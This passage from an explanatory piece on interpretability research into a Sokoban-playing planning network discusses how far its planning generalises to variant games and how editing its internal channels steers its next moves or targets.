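- **Teleporters:** Suppose a box that entered one square came out on the other side of the board. A search program would need one extra transition. A 3×3 kernel can't connect the two squares, and pool-and-inject can't tell the network exactly where the box should reappear.
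- **Matching boxes and targets:** Suppose each box had to go to a target of its own colour. The path channels don't record which box a path belongs to, so the agent might still send a box to the wrong target even if it could see the colours.

Retraining might produce a network that could handle any of these games. The Cambridge group's experiment with Mini PacMan shows that the DRC architecture isn't limited to Sokoban. But the group trained a new network for that game, so the experiment doesn't test whether one trained network can move between games. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

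A change that keeps the rules the same can still expose a narrow method, as adding loops did for the maze network. Knutson and colleagues say it remains uncertain whether any of the networks they tested has truly learned an algorithm. Larger boards alone are therefore a poor test of generality. For the Sokoban agent, levels with unusual dependencies between boxes would be more informative than levels that only lengthen the paths.

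### Redirecting the agent from inside

If the network has a planning procedure separate from its goal, experimenters should be able to change only the goal and have the procedure produce a new plan. So far, they have mostly changed the plan directly.

Editing the channels for the next action almost completely controls the agent's next move. Taufeeque and colleagues report success rates of 98.9 per cent for the grid-next-action channels and 99.7 per cent for the pooled-next-action channels. These edits take effect after planning is over, so they don't show that the network can pursue a different goal. Editing the box-movement channels changes an earlier stage, but it still sets the direction of the push. In the Cambridge experiments, the experimenters marked the start of a route and the network filled in the rest. That shows more flexibility, although the agent still had to put the boxes on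 the usual targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to changing a goal when they used a probe to edit which target the agent would fill next. The edits rarely worked, but this doesn't show that the goal can't be changed. The probe may have read information that doesn't control the choice, or the network may not store that choice in any single place. The order in which the agent fills targets might simply result from which path is strongest and which push it can reach first.

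Taufeeque and colleagues don't report any experiment that moves a target by editing the channels that mark it. Such an edit might fail even if those channels represent the goal, because the encoder also sends target information directly to the path channels at every tick. The experimenters would also have to cancel the signal from the real target.

Adding a target's pattern to the encoder's output would be a poor test. The encoder has no nonlinearity, so this is equivalent to adding the target's colour to the image, and the agent would be expected to respond to that. A better experiment would leave the encoder's output alone, edit only the target channels in the hidden state, and check whether new paths extended backward from the chosen square. If they did, and the agent delivered a box there, the target channels would be a usable internal goal. The agent could still aim only for squares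 where a box could go.
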